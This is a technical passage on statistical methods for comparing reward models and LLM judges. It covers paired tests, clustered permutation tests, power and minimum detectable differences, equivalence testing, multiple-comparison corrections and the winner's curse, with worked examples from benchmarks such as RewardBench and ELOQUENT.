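Readers often check whether two models' intervals overlap and conclude that there is no real difference if they do. This is too strict, because it amounts to adding the two margins of error. If the models have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between their results is r, the standard error of the gap is

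sqrt(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂).

The standard error of the gap equals s₁ + s₂ only if r is −1. For any other correlation, the gap can be significant while the intervals overlap. The standard error falls as r rises.

The next table shows the effect for two reward models with accuracies near 90% on RewardBench 2's 450 safety prompts. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 5.5 points. (At this accuracy, the correlation can't fall below about −0.11, the value for two models that never miss the same prompt.)

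| Correlation between results | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.1 points |
| 0 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points |
| 0.8 | 1.8 points |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained language models to imitate particular people, then showed human judges one real message and one generated message and asked which was real. On chat data, judges picked the generated message 57% of the time (52.0% to 62.0%) when it came from the model trained with the paper's new method, and 50% of the time (44.5% to 55.5%) when it came from a model trained to match the content of real messages. The intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 7.2 ± 5.8 points (p = 0.022).

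The correlation is usually positive, since some comparisons are hard for everyone. In the fine-tuned judge example, it ranges from 0.72 for a split of 7 to 0 down to −0.14 for 16 to 9. It can be clearly negative if two models have opposite biases. On the original RewardBench, Qwen1.5 14B Chat prefers refusals too often and UltraRM 13B prefers compliance too often, so each tends to be right where the other is wrong. From their published accuracies on the two kinds of safety prompts, the correlation would be about −0.25 even if their errors were unrelated within each kind. The standard error of the gap would then be 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 for two unrelated models. (This assumes the mix of prompts could vary between samples. If it is fixed, an evaluator should compute the gap separately for each kind of prompt and combine the results, which removes this source of correlation.)

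Philippov and colleagues correctly say that a paired test can separate two systems whose intervals overlap. They also claim that the opposite happens more often in their results, and that "two systems with non-overlapping marginal intervals can fail to separate" under a paired test.

If two models' ordinary 95% intervals don't overlap, the paired test is also significant, whatever the correlation. The gap between their accuracies exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors, and the standard error of the gap is never larger than s₁ + s₂. Exceptions occur only when something else differs, such as an exact test on a handful of comparisons or a stricter threshold because of many tests. Neither would make exceptions common with 4,861 test items.

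Their leading systems don't show the pattern either:

| System | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 95.0 to 96.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 94.6 to 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 94.3 to 95.5 |

All three intervals overlap, although Philippov and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the first clears the third. The paired interval for the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 0.08 to 1.28 points, with p = 0.03. This is the opposite of the claimed pattern, since the separate intervals overlap and the paired test finds a difference. (The difference is no longer significant after they correct for making three tests.)

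The width of that paired interval implies a correlation of about 0.5 and roughly 220 discordant items. Pairing made the comparison noticeably more sensitive without new data, since treating the two systems as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.11.

### Paired tests when comparisons share a prompt

McNemar's test treats each discordant comparison as a separate coin toss. If a model wins several comparisons on one prompt because it understands the topic better, they are closer to a single toss. The remedy is to work with net wins per prompt. For each prompt, let D be the number of comparisons that only model 1 gets right minus the number that only model 2 gets right. The clustered version of the chi-square test uses

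z = (sum of D)/sqrt(sum of D²),

which is significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With one comparison per prompt, D² is 1 for each discordant comparison, and z² is the ordinary McNemar statistic.

The formula needs a reasonable number of prompts on which the models differ. With few of them, a *sign-flip permutation test* is safer:

1. Calculate D for every prompt and add up the values.
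2. Flip the signs of the D values in every possible combination, and add them up each time. If the models are equally good, each prompt's result could just as easily have favored the other model.
3. The p-value is the share of combinations whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With m prompts whose D isn't zero, there are 2^m combinations. If m is large, a computer can use a random sample of several thousand. With one comparison per prompt, the test is the exact McNemar test. Counting combinations that tie with the observed sum as half gives the mid-p version.

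Clustering can change the conclusion. Suppose the split between the two Llama judges was 9 to 2, and the 11 discordant comparisons came from five instructions with net wins of 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1. Of the 32 ways to assign signs to these net wins, 10 give a sum of at least 7 or at most −7, so p is 0.31 instead of 0.065. If the split was 7 to 0 and all seven came from one instruction, p would be 1, because reversing that instruction's sign gives an equally large difference.

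The *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the same gap. It draws prompts with replacement, as for a single model, but keeps both models' results for each prompt drawn. The evaluator recomputes both scores on the resample and records the difference. Drawing separate resamples for the two models would discard the correlation between their results and usually make the interval too wide.

When independent comparisons split 7 to 0 against the original judge, no bootstrap resample contains a win for that judge. The bootstrap interval is 2.0 to 12.1 points, lower at both ends than Tango's interval of 3.1 to 13.9 points.

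Wang and colleagues used both methods in their study of imitated people. Each dataset had 100 target people, with six human judgments for each target and model. For each target, they computed the difference between the shares of judgments that favored each model. They then resampled the 100 targets a million times to get the interval, and flipped the signs of the differences to get the p-value. Working with one difference per target keeps the six judgments for that target together.

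However, it leaves out another kind of clustering. They divided the targets into ten groups, and the same six participants judged all ten targets in a group for a given model. If some participants are easier to fool than others, the results for targets in the same group are correlated. Flipping whole groups would account for this, but with only ten groups, the test would have 1,024 combinations and be less likely to detect a difference. Their p-value for the new method against basic fine-tuning on chat data is 0.044, close enough to 0.05 that flipping groups could change whether the result is significant.

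### A paired bootstrap with a reward model

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. In one test, this explainer writes three short explanations for each of 300 response pairs. Another language model then reads an explanation and the two responses and picks the response that fits the explanation better. The explanation is correct if the reward model preferred that response.

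Accuracy here means agreement with a reward model, not with human labels, but the statistical problem is the same. Each pair of responses has three results, so He and colleagues resampled response pairs instead of individual explanations. They trained the explainer three times with different random seeds and compared each version with GPT-4o on the same 300 pairs:

| Training run | Accuracy gap over GPT-4o | 95% interval | p |
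|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 6.6 to 13.2 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 8.4 points | 5.0 to 11.9 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 9.5 points | 6.4 to 12.7 | 0.0002 |

The p-values are probably identical because each is the smallest value that the number of resamples allows. The three results are not independent, since they all use the same response pairs and GPT-4o answers, but they do show that the gap doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

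Anyone running a paired test has to use the items that both systems answered, or state how they count missing answers. GPT-4o's published accuracy for this reward model, 76.89%, is 692 of 900 explanations. The explainer's accuracy in the first run, 86.84%, isn't a whole number of explanations out of 900, so its denominator was apparently different. For the third run, subtracting the published accuracies gives 9.0 points instead of 9.5.

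### How well paired intervals work in small samples

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired results to measure how often different intervals contain the true accuracy gap. For each simulated pair of models, they drew two accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, along with a correlation. They then drew two correlated normal variables for each question and counted a model's answer as right if its variable was above zero. The correlations averaged one third, and about 19% were negative. They used the same number and sizes of datasets as in their other simulations.

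They compared normal-theory and bootstrap intervals with Bayesian ones, including versions that ignored the pairing. In small samples, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true gap much too rarely. One reason is that a small sample may include no questions on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, this happens in about 35% of ten-question samples, and both the normal-theory and the bootstrap interval then shrink to a single point at zero.

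The paired Bayesian method works like the method for clusters, except that each draw is a pair of accuracies and a correlation, weighted by the probability of the observed 2×2 table given those values. The ends of the interval are percentiles of the difference between the two accuracies across the weighted draws.

This method performed best, though the data again came from the priors it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed how they generated the accuracies, its coverage approached the intended level at least as quickly as the paired normal-theory interval's did. With both true accuracies fixed, the two methods had very similar coverage when the accuracies were equal, and the Bayesian method had better coverage as the true gap grew. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method, but they also consider it reasonable to use a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing.

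The experiment leaves open whether non-Bayesian intervals also work for paired data, because the paired methods the paper describes don't include a score interval such as Tango's. The paper mentions an interval by Newcombe only for independent samples, and sets it aside as harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. For a single accuracy, the Wilson interval did about as well as the Bayesian one in the paper's tests, so Tango's interval, which uses the same principle, might do similarly well on paired data.

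### Choosing a method

For most per-criterion comparisons, the choice of test depends on the score and the number of discordant comparisons. The cutoff of 25 discordant comparisons is a rule of thumb.

| Situation | Test | Interval | If comparisons share prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, up to about 25 discordant comparisons | Mid-p McNemar | Tango | Flip signs by prompt; adjust Tango's interval for clustering |
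| Accuracy, more discordant comparisons | Chi-square McNemar | Tango, or 1.96 standard errors | Use z from net wins per prompt and a clustered standard error |
| Balanced accuracy, kappa or an average of criteria | Permutation test that swaps predictions | Paired bootstrap | Swap and resample whole prompts |

The exact form of McNemar's test is preferable to the mid-p form if a false positive would have serious consequences, for instance if a developer would replace a safety judge based on the result.

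The clustered standard error of the gap is

(1/n) × sqrt(sum over prompts of (D − m × gap)²),

where m is the number of comparisons for the prompt. Squaring its ratio to the ordinary standard error gives a design effect, and dividing all four cells of the 2×2 table by that number before computing Tango's interval makes the interval allow for clustering. The adjustment is rough if few prompts contain discordant comparisons, and it can't rescue a result that depends on one or two of them.

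Balanced accuracy and kappa aren't simple averages over comparisons, so flipping the signs of differences isn't enough to test them. The permutation test instead tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' predictions on it, then recomputes both models' scores. It repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a gap at least as large as the real one in either direction.

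## How large a difference a subset can detect

The *power* of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the test finds with a stated probability, usually 80%. An evaluator can estimate both before running the two models being compared, to check whether a subset is large enough to detect the difference of interest. On RewardBench 2's 450 safety prompts, a paired test would typically miss a true difference of 2 percentage points about three times in four.

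### The paired sample-size formula

Let d be the share of comparisons that are discordant (only one of the two models gets them right), and let g be the true gap between the models' accuracies. The required number of comparisons follows from two conditions:

1. The observed gap has to be significant. If the models were equally accurate, its standard error would be sqrt(d/n), so the threshold is 1.96 × sqrt(d/n).
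2. The observed gap has to pass that threshold in 80% of samples. It varies around g with a standard error of sqrt((d − g²)/n), and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The true gap must therefore be 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold.

Setting g equal to the sum of the two terms and solving for n gives

n = [1.96 × sqrt(d) + 0.84 × sqrt(d − g²)]² / g².

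With d = 10%, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 1,960 independent comparisons, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 312. With 450, the smallest detectable gap is about 4 points.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend approximating the minimum detectable difference as 2.8 × sqrt(d/n), which is slightly too large because it ignores g². They applied this formula to a study of four language models, each tested on 500 questions per benchmark before and after compression (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). The formula gives 4.0 points if d is 10% and 2.8 points if d is 5%. The largest change they observed was 3.2 points, but they had not saved the individual answers, so they could neither measure d nor test the change.

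The minimum detectable difference is larger than the threshold for significance. With 450 comparisons and d = 10%, any observed gap above 2.9 points is significant. But if the true gap is 2.9 points, the observed gap will exceed the threshold only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

### What typical subsets can detect

Choosing d is the hard part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. So for two models of similar accuracy, d is roughly 5% when both score about 95%, 10% when they score about 89%, and 20% when they score about 72%. This rule comes from tests such as programming and math problems, so it is only a starting point for preference benchmarks.

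Two versions of the same model may disagree less, but this isn't guaranteed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons of a language model with a compressed version of itself. The median discordant share was 12%, though only 4.8% in the newer of the paper's two collections.

A pilot on development data gives a more relevant estimate, if the pilot is large enough. With 99 comparisons and an observed d of 10%, the 95% interval for d runs from about 6% to 18%.

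The table gives the minimum detectable difference in percentage points. The first row assumes that safety comparisons in the ELOQUENT test split are decisive as often as in the development split, where 3 of 99 were decisive.

| Subset | n | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELOQUENT test split, decisive for safety (estimated) | 38 | – | – | 19.7 |
| ELOQUENT development split, any criterion | 99 | – | 8.8 | 12.4 |
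| RM-Bench, harmless safety prompts | 157 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 450 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 475 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| RewardBench, safety | 740 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| ELOQUENT test split, any criterion | 1,248 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, adjusted for clustering | 446 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

A dash means that no gap is detectable with 80% power. The gap can't be larger than the discordant share, and in these cases the test would have less than 80% power even if one model won every discordant comparison.

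The last row assumes that differences between two models cluster within prompts as strongly as one model's results did in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.2 and a design effect of 2.8. With that much clustering, the ELOQUENT test split is no more sensitive than RewardBench 2's safety set, which has about a third as many comparisons. The design effect for a gap between two models can differ from the one for a single model's accuracy.

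The formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues distrust below a few hundred items, so simulation is safer for small subsets. One generates many artificial test sets with the assumed d and g, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. The formula works well for the development split row with d = 10%, where the exact McNemar test has 79% power for a gap of 8.8 points.

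### What low power does to published findings

When power is low, evaluators miss many real differences and tend to overestimate the ones they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 500 test items, a true gap of 2 points and d = 10%. In the paper's simulation, McNemar's test detected the gap only about 25% of the time (the formula gives 29%). When the result was significant, the observed gap was on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor was only 1.1.

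The exaggeration comes from selection. A small test can reach significance only if the observed gap happens to be large. If the true gap is very small, chance can even produce a significant result in favor of the worse model. Here is the calculation for 450 comparisons with d = 10%:

| True gap | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant results that favor the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
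| 0.5 points | 6% | 3.5 points | 17% |
| 1 point | 10% | 3.6 points | 4% |
| 2 points | 27% | 3.8 points | 0.2% |
| 4 points | 77% | 4.6 points | almost none |

The third column barely changes between the first three rows. If researchers publish only significant results, a reader who sees a gap of 3.6 points can't tell whether the true gap is half a point or 2 points. (The winner's curse on leaderboards is a similar effect.)

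Card and colleagues found that small test sets were a problem in language technology at the time. In the papers they surveyed that claimed a new best result on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the average claimed improvement on the three smallest tests was well below the minimum detectable difference. On a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, for example, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, while the minimum detectable difference was about 1.62 points.

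Safety tests for current language models have the same problem, and it is worse because failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight test sets to detect a drop in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts for each model to reach 80% power.

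That calculation treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answer the same prompts and the safer one fails on half of the prompts the other fails on and no others, d is 0.5% and the paired formula gives about 1,570 prompts. If their failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed. The same arithmetic applies to two safety judges with accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. Even in the best case, telling them apart would take about three and a half times as many prompts as RewardBench 2's safety set contains.

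### Showing that two models are equally good

Because of low power, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that two models are equally accurate. On a small enough test, almost no two models would differ significantly.

Unlike a standard significance test, an *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the models differ meaningfully. The evaluator first states a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the paired gap lies entirely within the margin.

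Suppose the margin is 2 points and two reward models get exactly the same number of RewardBench 2 safety prompts right. With d = 10% and only 450 prompts, the 90% interval is ± 2.5 points. This extends past the margin, so the models fail the test despite their identical scores.

Singh gives a formula for the number of items such a test requires if the true gap is zero:

n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × sqrt(d)/margin]².

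For d = 10% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 1,546 items. Singh presents this as the requirement for 80% power, but the actual power is about 60%, because 0.84 allows the observed gap to land too far out in 20% of samples on each side. The correct value is 1.28, which raises the requirement by 39%, to about 2,140. Singh also writes that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence at the same margin. With the corrected value, detecting a difference takes slightly fewer (1,960). If the models truly differ by 1 point, certifying equivalence at the same margin takes about 6,200 items.

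The correction strengthens Singh's main point. In the two collections of compressed models, 69% and 78% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Two models with the same accuracy can also get different questions wrong. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed in accuracy by only 0.6 points on math problems, but on 17.7% of the problems only one of them was right. A developer who replaces one safety judge with another of the same accuracy may likewise get a different set of mistakes.

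### Which improvements to a judge hold up

Lail and Markham tested inexpensive ways to improve a language-model judge on RewardBench 2. The judge rated each of four responses from 1 to 10, and a comparison counted as a hit only if the correct response was rated above the other three. In one change, they added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying what mattered in each category. For safety, they told the judge to focus on whether the response appropriately refuses harmful requests. In another, they replaced each rating with the average of eight ratings.

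The published results include a 95% interval for each accuracy but no paired intervals for the gains within a category. If the two accuracies being compared are independent, the margin for a gain is the square root of the sum of their squared interval half-widths. The table shows this margin, in percentage points, in parentheses after each gain for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Category | Original accuracy | Added sentence | Eight ratings | Both |
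|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.4 ± 3.8 | +1.5 (± 5.3) | +10.3 (± 4.8) | +12.7 (± 4.7) |
| Focus | 70.1 ± 4.1 | +2.2 (± 5.7) | +11.7 (± 5.3) | +12.7 (± 5.3) |
| Math | 61.2 ± 6.8 | +12.0 (± 9.3) | +13.7 (± 9.3) | +18.0 (± 9.0) |
| Precise instructions | 34.0 ± 7.6 | −1.9 (± 10.5) | +10.7 (± 11.0) | +14.8 (± 10.9) |
| Safety | 87.3 ± 3.2 | +3.3 (± 4.3) | +4.8 (± 4.1) | +5.9 (± 4.1) |

The gains from both changes together exceed the margin in every category. The gains from eight ratings alone also exceed it in every category except precise instructions, where the gain falls just short. Even a slight positive correlation between the two sets of results would make that gain significant. The added sentence has a clear effect only on math.

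The 3.3-point gain on safety is larger than the half-width of either safety accuracy's confidence interval but smaller than the margin for independent results. On 441 prompts, it amounts to about 14 or 15 comparisons, which would be significant in a paired test if the discordant share was below roughly 12%. Wang's rule gives a share of about 10%, so the gain may well be significant, but confirming this would require the individual results. On factuality, the discordant share would have to be below 3% for the difference to be significant, which is implausible for a judge whose ratings vary from one run to the next.

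Adding the sentence to a judge that already averages eight ratings raises its overall accuracy by 2.1 points. Lail and Markham's paired bootstrap across all categories supports this gain. The gains in individual categories range from 1.0 to 4.3 points, but none exceeds its margin for independent results, so the data don't establish which categories benefit.

Some of the benefit of averaging comes from the scoring rule, which counts every tie as a miss. Averaging reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had earned half a point, the most that Malik and colleagues' rule allows, the overall gain from averaging would shrink from 9.8 points to about 1.9. The true gain under that rule is probably between these figures, since some ties would have earned less than half a point.

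Lail and Markham also write that a smaller version of the judge, with the added sentence and eight ratings, matches the full-size judge with eight ratings at about a quarter of the cost. Both have an overall accuracy of 81.5%. An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points would support an overall match if the discordant share was below about 26%. That is likely, because even two judges with unrelated errors would have a share of only 30%. The judges may still differ on individual criteria. The smaller judge scores 2.8 points higher on safety. If the discordant share there is 10%, the 95% interval for that gap is −0.1 to 5.7, so the data would establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

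### Getting more precision from a limited budget

The simplest way to gain precision is to run a judge several times on each comparison and average its hits and misses. This removes some of the noise caused by randomness in the judge's answers without changing the accuracy being estimated. (Averaging the ratings before picking a winner, as Lail and Markham did, makes a different and usually better judge.) On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that averaging reduces the gap needed for significance in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which more answers per question cut the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated runs don't help with a reward model that always gives the same response the same score, and they don't reduce the uncertainty due to the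 choice of prompts.

**Enriched sampling** spends more of the labeling budget on comparisons where the responses are likely to differ on the criterion. Suppose 3% of a large pool of response pairs are decisive for safety. An automatic screen flags 10% of the pool, and 27% of the flagged pairs are decisive, compared with about 0.33% of the rest. Labeling 500 flagged and 500 unflagged pairs would yield about 137 decisive ones, compared with about 30 from labeling 1,000 random pairs.

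The evaluator estimates accuracy for the original pool by weighting each labeled pair by one divided by its chance of selection, so an unflagged pair counts nine times as much as a flagged one. Because of these unequal weights, the 137 decisive pairs provide about as much information as 83 equally weighted ones, which is still nearly three times as many as random sampling would provide. The method requires the evaluator to know the selection probabilities and every pair to have had some chance of selection. Leaving out the unflagged pairs would bias the score toward the kinds of harm the screen can detect, which are probably also the easiest for a preference model.

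**Pooling** combines the results of several benchmarks. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench together have 891 safety prompts, enough to detect a gap of about 3.0 points at d = 10%, compared with 4.2 for RewardBench 2 alone. The two benchmarks have different chance levels, so an evaluator should compute the gap between the models on each benchmark and average the gaps rather than combining the hits. The evaluator should also count any prompts that appear in both benchmarks only once.

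Pooling measures a single gap precisely only if the true gap is similar on both benchmarks. A reward model that favors refusals too often could lead on RewardBench 2's safety prompts and trail on RM-Bench's, about a third of which call for an answer, and the average would hide both results.

**Partial pooling** is a compromise between separate estimates and one common estimate. It moves each criterion's result toward the overall average, and noisier results move further:

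adjusted gap = average gap + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (observed gap − average gap),

where s is the standard error of the observed gap and t is the standard deviation of the true gaps across criteria. For instance, the added sentence in Lail and Markham's study raised overall accuracy by 3.0 points. If t were 3 points, the math gain of 12.0 would shrink to 5.6, while the safety gain would hardly move, from 3.3 to 3.2.

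The method assumes that, before seeing the data, one has no reason to expect a larger gap on one criterion than on another. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average but biases those for unusual criteria. If the sentence helps much more with math, the estimate of 5.6 is too low. Five criteria are also too few to estimate t precisely. The same method can pool across models instead, which pulls the estimate for an exceptionally good or bad model toward those for the others.

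**Prediction-powered inference** combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic ones. The evaluator measures how often the preference model agrees with the automatic labels, then uses the comparisons with human labels to correct the result:

estimated accuracy = agreement with automatic labels in the large set + (accuracy on human labels − agreement with automatic labels in the small set).

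Suppose a reward model picks the response people prefer 80% of the time. People label 200 comparisons, and a language-model judge labels the same 200 and another 5,000. With the human labels alone, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The table assumes that each comparison has two responses and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's. The last column is for a refined version that gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less reliable.

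| Judge's error rate | Agreement with the judge | Standard error | Standard error, refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 15% | 71% | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 68% | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |

Without the correction, the estimate would be 3 to 12 points too low even with millions of automatic labels, as the second column shows. The correction removes this bias, but most of the gain in precision depends on an accurate judge. When the judge makes as many errors as the reward model, the simple version is worse than using the human labels alone, and the refined version gives 200 human labels only the precision of about 270 used alone.

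*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies prediction-powered methods to choosing automatic metrics. It cites a 2025 paper whose title includes the phrase "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

The correction is valid only if the human-labeled comparisons are a random sample of the same population as the rest. If annotators skip hard truthfulness questions, as ELOQUENT's were told to, a correction estimated from the other comparisons will be wrong for the skipped ones. Rare labels also remain a problem, because at ELOQUENT's rates, 200 human labels would include only about six decisive safety comparisons, too few to measure how often the judge picks the wrong response as more harmful.

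## Ranking several models on several criteria

A test of two equally good models on one criterion has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A leaderboard allows many such tests, and a reader who scans it for large gaps is informally running all of them. The top model in a column also tends to have been lucky in the sample, so its score is usually too high. Both problems grow with the number of models, and splitting the score by criterion makes them worse because it adds columns and leaves fewer comparisons in each.

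### How the tests multiply

With k models there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and an evaluator can test each pair on every criterion. Ten models make 45 pairs, so five criteria give 225 tests. If all ten models were equally good on everything, about 11 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 63% on a single criterion and over 99% across five unrelated criteria.

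The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The table shows the smallest observed gap that is significant on 450 comparisons when 10% of them are discordant.

| Tests | What they cover | Threshold | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One pair, one criterion | 0.05 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | One pair, five criteria | 0.01 | 3.8 points |
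| 45 | Ten models, one criterion | 0.0011 | 4.9 points |
| 225 | Ten models, five criteria | 0.00022 | 5.5 points |

With 225 tests, the minimum detectable difference rises from 4.2 points to about 6.7. The evaluator can limit this increase by running fewer tests. Comparing nine models with a baseline chosen beforehand takes only nine tests per criterion. This doesn't work if the baseline is whichever model ranks first, because any of the 45 pairs could have been tested.

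### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Two other corrections reject at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni. Suppose an evaluator compares a new judge with an old one on five criteria and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Criterion | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | 1 × 0.05/5 = 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02 |
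| Overall quality | 0.034 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 3 × 0.05/5 = 0.03 |
| Safety | 0.038 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04 |
| Naturalness | 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | 5 × 0.05/5 = 0.05 |

*Holm's procedure* tests the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. Relevance passes, truthfulness passes narrowly, and overall quality fails. The evaluator can therefore claim differences on relevance and truthfulness, whereas Bonferroni would have allowed only the one on relevance.

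Holm's procedure keeps the probability of making any false claim at or below 5%. Suppose the judges are equally good on m of the criteria. When the procedure first reaches one of these, at least m criteria remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values is that small is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. This argument holds no matter how the tests are correlated, which matters here because the criteria share prompts.

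The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts with the largest p-value instead and moves to smaller ones until one is within its threshold. The evaluator accepts that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value. Naturalness fails and safety passes, so the evaluator claims four differences. Overall quality is one of them, even though its p-value is above its threshold. If the p-value for safety had been 0.045, the evaluator would have claimed neither the safety difference nor the overall quality difference.

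This procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false claims among the claims made. If it flags 40 of 225 differences, we should expect at most about two to be false. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. Tests of all pairs among the same models don't strictly meet this condition, but the procedure usually works well for them in practice.

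Holm's procedure is appropriate when every claim on the list needs to be true, for example if a developer will replace a judge because of any one of them. Benjamini-Hochberg is enough when only most of the claims need to be true, for example when choosing which differences to study further on new data.

Either correction would weaken the one promising result from fine-tuning the Llama judge on the ELOQUENT task. Its truthfulness gain had an exact p-value of at least 0.016 in McNemar's test, depending on how many comparisons were discordant. With five criteria, Holm's first threshold is 0.01, so the gain would not be significant under any split. (The mid-p form of the test would pass, at 0.008, but only if the fine-tuned judge won every discordant comparison.)

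### When one test needs no correction

An evaluator who names a single deciding criterion in advance can use the ordinary 5% threshold, because only one test determines the decision. For example, a developer might commit in writing, before seeing any results, to replacing the old judge if a new one is significantly more accurate on safety. Results for the other four criteria can't cause a false alarm in that decision because they don't affect it. The developer can still report them, either corrected for multiple comparisons or clearly labeled as exploratory.

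The plan should also fix the test set, the measure and the form of the test. Otherwise the developer could choose between plain and balanced accuracy after seeing the results, which is another way of running several tests. If the developer instead tests all five criteria and announces the best one, the chance of a false alarm is about 23% when the criteria are unrelated.

Two other plans avoid a correction:

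- The developer requires a significant gain on both safety and truthfulness. A false claim that the judge is better on both would need a false alarm on at least one, so its probability is at most 5%.
- The developer ranks the criteria by importance and tests them in that order at the 5% level, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. A false claim is possible only if the first criterion without a true difference gives a false alarm, which again has a probability of at most 5%.

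The second plan can waste evidence. If the safety test comes first and narrowly fails, the developer can't claim a gain on truthfulness, however large it is.

### The winner's curse

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't change the scores themselves, so the top score still tends to be too high and the bottom score too low. Suppose ten reward models all have a true safety accuracy of 90%, and each judges 450 comparisons. The standard error of each score is sqrt(0.9 × 0.1/450), or 1.4 points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, and the lowest is the same distance below it. On average, the top model would therefore score about 92.2% and the bottom model about 87.8%, a gap of more than 4 points between models with the same true accuracy.

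This is the *winner's curse*. Each model's score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, but the top score tends to overestimate the leader's accuracy, because a model is more likely to rank first when its score is high by chance. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this. In the example, the leader's 95% Wilson interval would lie entirely above 90% on about one leaderboard in five.

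The calculation changes if all the models judge the same comparisons. An unusually easy sample raises every score together, which has no effect on who wins. Only the part of the luck that differs between models can be selected for. If the correlation between any two models' results is r, the average overstatement is

standard error × e × sqrt(1 − r),

where e is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values, k being the number of models. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For equally good models, the same quantity equals e × sqrt(d/(2n)), where d is the discordant share and n is the number of comparisons.

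| Equally good models | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 50 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |

The winner's score is also overstated less when the models' true accuracies are further apart. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 independent tasks. If the true accuracies are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is about 1.25 percentage points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If they are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins, and the overstatement is less than 0.01 points.

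### Four settings and 99 comparisons

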